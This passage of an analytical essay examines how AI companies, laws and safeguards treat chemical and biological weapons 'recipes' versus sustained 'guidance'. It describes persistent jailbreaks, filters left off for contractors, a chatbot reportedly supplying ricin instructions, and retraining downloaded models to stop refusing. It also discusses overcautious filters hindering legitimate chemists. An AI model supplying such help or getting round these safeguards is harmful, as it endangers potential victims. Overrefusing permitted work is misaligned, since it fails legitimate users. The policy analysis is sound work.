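OpenAI's High threshold covers creating a threat and doesn't require help with using it, so it gives the most weight to the concern about recipes. But the model must enable novices to create the threat, and OpenAI compares them with people who have unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Someone with unlimited time on a 2021 search engine would probably find the published descriptions of familiar agents, so a recipe for one of those would add little. Because the date is fixed, the baseline also excludes later models.

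Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, which a recipe could in principle raise by leading more people to try. An earlier version from February 2025 was closer to the idea of a recipe because it concerned significant help with "dual-use scientific protocols", but that help also had to substantially increase a person's ability to cause mass casualties.

A recipe cannot meet Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which covers novel weapons, because a recipe describes an agent that already exists. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that would need one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world without the model's help. The weapon would have to be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic (2026) says it revised the threshold in May 2026 to more closely match the threat it was worried about. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic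 Risk Report*, thinks the new version is too narrow, because replacing scarce experts is only one way a model could help with a novel weapon.

### Why Anthropic worries about months of help

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains the reasoning behind CB-1. The company is concerned that people with modest resources who attempt mass murder might kill many more if they had a chemical or biological weapon. It thinks a sufficiently capable model could help such people far more than the public internet does, and raise novices to the level of experts.

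Anthropic expects the main threat to be a biological project lasting months. A non-expert would probably need "substantial and persistent guidance", meaning dozens of questions over weeks or months. Anthropic therefore worries most about jailbreaks that keep working across many questions without making the answers worse. Someone whose jailbreak worked only briefly or produced poor answers would probably struggle to finish the project.

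This is a strong argument for treating guidance as the larger biological concern. As with Amodei's version, the need for repeated help also applies to chemistry, but the time estimate does not, and Anthropic gives no such estimate for chemical weapons. If a chemical project takes fewer steps, one long session could cover more of it.

Anthropic ranks chemical weapons below biological ones because an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to reach catastrophic levels, which would give the authorities chances to intervene. That argument is reasonable for catastrophes but less reassuring about a single attack like the one in Tokyo, which was terrible but far smaller in scale than a pandemic. Anthropic says it will keep examining chemical threats.

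The company also says it no longer analyses radiological and nuclear weapons in the same way because it believes that access to materials limits those weapons, whereas knowledge can speed up chemical and biological work much more. Chemical weapons fall somewhere between biological and nuclear weapons in this respect, since knowledge helps but controls on precursors are also one of the main obstacles.

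#### Whether one session could be enough

Anthropic admits that a non-expert might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. It is not confident about this, but it expects people with months to spend to gain far more from continuing help than from a single session. If it is wrong, it still expects, with less confidence, that its safeguards will reduce the risk.

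thezvi agrees that sustained help is the greater danger but thinks a single exchange could matter a lot. A person may face only one or a few bottlenecks, and one good answer might remove the one that counts.

Anthropic's argument can be right about novices, and thezvi's about people like the competent chemist who lacks only a method. Suppose, using invented figures, that a project has six steps a novice finds hard, and that good advice raises the chance of completing each one from 30 to 80 per cent. An unaided novice has a 0.07 per cent chance of completing all six. Advice on one step raises this to 0.19 per cent, and advice on all six raises it to 26 per cent. A specialist who finds only one step hard goes from 30 to 80 per cent with a single answer.

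#### How sure the company is

In February, Anthropic thought its best-protected models might meet CB-1 but was highly uncertain. It gave three reasons why it is hard to judge real danger from test results: it did not know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagreed about how much tacit knowledge matters, and it had to test models on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. It rated the catastrophic risk remaining after its safeguards as "very low but not negligible".

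By August the company was acting as though its models had crossed the threshold, according to an article on the investment site Webull. thezvi reports that by then the company rated the biological risk "low" but not negligible.

### What the law covers

A federal criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), comes close to separating recipes from guidance, although it uses neither word. The 1999 law covers teaching the making or use of explosives and weapons of mass destruction, including weapons that work by releasing toxic chemicals. It also covers distributing information on the subject. Either is a crime if the person intends the information to further a federal crime of violence, or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one.

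The statute makes no exception for information that is already public. The Justice Department told Congress in 1997 that bomb-making instructions were easy to find, and Congress passed the law anyway. But someone who posts a recipe publicly usually knows nothing about individual readers, so a prosecutor would have to prove intent. An adviser who talks to one person for weeks is much more likely to learn what that person is planning. The statute therefore applies more easily to a human who gives guidance than to one who publishes a recipe.

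The statute is hard to apply to chatbots. A model is not a legal person, and the company that runs it ordinarily neither intends the crime nor knows of it. A log that nobody read would be weak evidence that the company knew. The evidence would be stronger if an employee had read the log, understood the user's plan and left the account open. Courts have not yet settled how the statute applies in these situations.

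The federal statute 18 U.S.C. 229 makes the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban part of American criminal law. It forbids assisting anyone "in any way" to make or use a chemical weapon. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), however, the Supreme Court declined to apply it to a woman who had tried to injure a romantic rival with toxic chemicals and had caused one minor burn. The Court thought Congress had not clearly meant to turn ordinary local assaults into chemical weapons crimes. Small poisonings are therefore mostly a matter for state law, even when the poison appears in arms-control treaties.

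#### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates the developers of the largest models. One of the catastrophic risks it covers is a model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

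The law excludes information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (the law's term for a large general-purpose model). This makes the "already public" argument a legal rule. The exclusion covers a recipe that matches a published one, but it will hardly ever cover a diagnosis of what went wrong in one person's flask, because nothing similar is likely to exist elsewhere. It is harder to apply when a model gathers scattered facts into a correct protocol. Each fact may be public, but one can argue, as the US government did against *The Progressive*, that the combination is not.

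Another chatbot does not count as a public source under SB 53, so developers can't avoid the definition by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answer. This rule is sensible because the baseline would otherwise rise with every release.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It does not ban any particular answer from a model. For chemical weapons, reportable incidents are mostly those where harm has already happened, so a company that catches someone asking for a recipe and closes the account has no incident to report.

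New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered harm to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage, including harm from creating or using a chemical weapon. Amendments in 2026 brought most of the text close to California's law but kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Both laws have the same gap, because a user's dangerous questions are not in themselves an incident.

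#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's description of chemical and biological risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". It covers the design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use of weapons or related materials, so it includes help with buying supplies as well as help with chemistry.

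The EU's description has no exception for public information. A recipe could fall under it if it significantly lowered a barrier, which depends on how hard the recipe would have been for the person to find elsewhere. California and the EU may reach the same answer for a well-known agent, but they could differ over a rarely published method or a model that makes a public text much easier to use.

The US government can also use export controls. According to Antena 3's *WSJ*, a Romanian account of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, the Commerce Department restricted use of two Anthropic models abroad, and the company suspended all access to them in response. The department lifted the restrictions after Anthropic said it had removed ways of getting round the safeguards. Export controls are quicker than legislation, but they apply to a whole model and don't separate dangerous conversations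 from harmless ones.

### Which safeguards answer which concern

Most safeguards have some effect on both recipes and guidance, but the effects are very uneven.

| Safeguard | Effect on recipes | Effect on guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Removing hazardous text from training data | The model has less to recall | Small, because general chemistry remains |
| Refusals and output filters | Can stop the answer completely | Stop openly dangerous questions, but may miss ordinary-looking ones |
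| Review of whole conversations | Often too late | Can reveal a purpose that no single question shows |
| Suspending accounts | Too late if the user has saved the text | Ends the help, at least from that service |
| Vetted access | Keeps detailed answers for people the company has checked | The same, with continuing checks on how they use it |
| Reporting to authorities | Police can still act on the person's intent | Police may be able to act before the work is finished |
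| Controls on materials | Work wherever the recipe came from | Limit what good advice can achieve |

An output filter suits recipes because the dangerous material is in one place. Anthropic trains separate models as filters, using examples of prohibited, borderline and clearly permissible conversations. These filters check both the user's messages and the language model's replies during the conversation. In May 2025 they covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic has since extended them to the most worrying chemical content.

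Production guidance is harder to filter than recipes because much of it looks like ordinary chemistry. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that anyone could get significant help by asking only about harmless-looking topics, because it designed its filters to limit this. Outsiders have little evidence to judge this claim for chemistry. The company pays people who find ways past the filters, but in February it was scoring their attempts on eight questions, all about biology.

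Someone who needs guidance has to keep coming back to the model, which gives safeguards more chances to notice them. If a reviewing system has a 5 per cent chance of noticing any one suspicious exchange, it will notice someone who has 40 of them 87 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^40). In reality the chances are not independent, and a careful user may look innocent every time. Repeated exchanges still give reviewers an advantage that they don't have with a recipe, which a person can copy once and reread without returning to the model.

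It is therefore surprising that Anthropic now puts less emphasis on reviewing conversations afterwards. In 2025 it called this monitoring an important backstop, partly because a system that need not respond instantly can analyse a conversation more thoroughly. By February 2026 it had downgraded the measure because the results were not "actionable enough". The company may be right that its live filters do more good, but if the main danger is help that lasts for months, past conversations should be one of the best places to look for it.

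Safeguards can also fail because they are not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Many of the outside firms that vetted these people could not have screened out even the kind of person CB-1 covers.

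Most of these contractors could hold open-ended conversations, so the gap exposed guidance as well as recipes. There is no sign that anyone used it to work on a weapon. According to thezvi, Anthropic's main worry is that similar mistakes may exist elsewhere, and he thinks that is the right worry. A threshold decision based on a filter's test results is much less reliable if the filter is off for a year.

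Controls on materials work independently of AI companies. A supplier who refuses an order obstructs the buyer whether the instructions came from a chatbot, a library or a friend. These controls suit chemistry especially well because they limit the size of an attack, though they can't stop a small poisoning that needs no controlled chemical.

### The users OpenAI banned but did not report

On 25 July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* published an investigation that tested several of these measures at once, although it concerned pathogens and poisons more than chemical weapons. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises the investigation, which reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons since the summer of 2025. OpenAI said most of the questions were about poisons. The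 *Journal*'s sources included current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons.

Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and, according to the South Korean outlet Herald Corp, found some of the answers lethally accurate. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell US law enforcement.

According to Antena 3, ChatGPT gave a user detailed instructions for making ricin, and the user then said they intended to kill their parents. OpenAI suspended that account too, again without alerting the authorities.

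The instructions were apparently a recipe, and the case is a reason not to dismiss recipes altogether. Poisoning two people at home takes much less work than attacking a city, so the difficulty of the later stages protects potential victims less. It is still unknown whether the instructions would have worked for that user, or whether the user meant the threat. The plan was also far too small to fall under CB-1 or SB 53. Policies about catastrophic risk leave this sort of crime to ordinary refusals and the police.

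The user still had the instructions after the suspension. Suspension would have stopped them from asking for help when something went wrong, unless they opened another account or used another chatbot. Only a report could have brought in someone able to check on the parents.

#### OpenAI's reply and the question of a duty to report

An OpenAI spokesperson told the *Journal* that the company's safety measures had become "significantly stronger", and that it tests every model for safety before release and trains it to refuse anyone who wants help hurting people. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, the company says it contacts law enforcement when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm.

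That standard makes sense for the great majority of these users, who may have been curious, writing fiction or testing the chatbot. But a stated intention to kill two particular people, straight after a request for poison, seems to come at least close to meeting it. OpenAI may have known something that made the threat less credible, but the published accounts do not explain its decision.

No federal law required a report. According to IBTimes UK, companies decide for themselves when activity warrants a suspension, further review or a call to the authorities, and they argue that this flexibility lets them deal with threats without obstructing legitimate users. The central issue in CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) is whether OpenAI should have notified the police.

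Other companies use their discretion differently, or at least describe it differently. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate" after disrupting misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. The misuse fell into seven areas, which included biological misuse and conventional weapons but not chemical weapons. Anthropic picked only the most notable and novel cases, so this absence is weak evidence that nobody attempted chemical weapons misuse.

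American law already requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, though they do not have to search for it. It also allows them to give the authorities a user's messages in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. Lawmakers could extend the reporting duty by requiring services to report users who ask for help with a weapon and reveal that they mean to hurt someone.

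The threshold companies set for reporting users to the police would matter a great deal. Suppose a million people discuss toxic chemicals with a chatbot, ten of them intend to hurt someone, and a system flags nine of those ten and one in a thousand of the others. It will flag about 1,000 innocent people as well as the nine. If companies reported everyone flagged, fewer than one report in a hundred would concern a real plotter, and the police would soon learn to ignore the reports. Also requiring a stated intention to hurt someone would remove most of the false alarms. That rule would miss plotters who keep their plans to themselves, but it would have covered the user who talked about killing their parents.

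### What the safeguards cost other people

A strict filter hinders some people more than others. A history teacher explaining the gas attacks of the First World War mostly needs bare facts, which are in textbooks if a chatbot refuses. An emergency planner needs to know how a toxic release might affect a town, and asking about that can look like an interest in causing one. A working chemist may need help with a reaction that has gone wrong, and that help looks nearly identical to the guidance that worries Anthropic.

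Refusing to print recipes for known agents therefore does little to hinder legitimate users. Very few of them need a recipe from a chatbot, and those who do can usually get it from the professional literature. If a text is already public and easy to find, withholding it prevents little harm but also causes little inconvenience. Refusing to help with failed experiments would prevent more harm but hinder legitimate users far more, because it would take away much of what makes a model useful in a laboratory.

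The Decoder, citing the *Journal*'s investigation, reports that OpenAI executives told staff the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. OpenAI had rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. It lowered the rating that autumn, although employees had kept finding troubling answers. By contrast, thezvi calls Anthropic's filters on Claude Mythos 5 "draconian" towards everything biological.

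Companies usually compromise by giving access to vetted users. OpenAI has a controlled access programme for approved researchers and organisations. Anthropic lets one large life-sciences company use up to 10,000 exemptions from its filters, and a few hundred other users had exemptions in February 2026. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions in large organisations only to employees who can show that they need them. It also offers a separate service without the filters to US government users with security clearances.

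This works well for a pharmaceutical company with a legal department. Anthropic's original criteria included an established relationship with the company, checks on the organisation's legitimacy and security, and a record of following the rules. A schoolteacher or a small town's emergency planner would have trouble meeting them. They will mostly have to rely on what the standard filters allow, so the filters' accuracy matters more to them than to a large laboratory.

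Exemptions also create a new risk, since an attacker could get one by deception or steal the credentials of someone who has one. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely but not implausible, and expects to grant more exemptions over time. It monitors how exempt customers use the model and watches for stolen credentials. This monitoring matters mainly for guidance, because an attacker seeking guidance would have to keep using the exemption while Anthropic monitored its use.

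### When anyone can download the model

All of this assumes the company runs the model on its own computers. If it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy in private. The company can no longer read the conversations, close the account, check who the user is or call the police, and it can't withdraw copies that people already have. Users can also remove any separate filter and train the model to stop refusing.

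Publishing a model's weights thus removes the safeguards that do most against guidance, along with much of the protection against recipes. Removing hazardous text before training still offers some protection because a downloaded model cannot recall information it never learned, although a determined user with the right data can try to teach it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered dangerous biology material out of the training data for fairly small models, then trained the finished models on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this retraining much better than models with other kinds of protection, and they did not become noticeably worse at unrelated tasks. But they could still use the missing information when a prompt contained it.

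That weakness matters if a person already has a recipe. They could give it to the model and ask what they had done wrong, and general knowledge of chemistry might be enough for a useful reply. Filtering out all of that knowledge would make the model nearly useless to chemists. The result comes from small models and biological questions, so it shows that this kind of protection has a gap, but not how much a capable chemistry model could do with a recipe the user supplies.

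The developer of a downloadable model therefore has to make its most important decision before release, because nobody can add conversation review later, as OpenAI and Anthropic can for the models they host. A would-be poisoner using such a model still has to buy chemicals, and the supplier who takes the order may be the first person able to notice.
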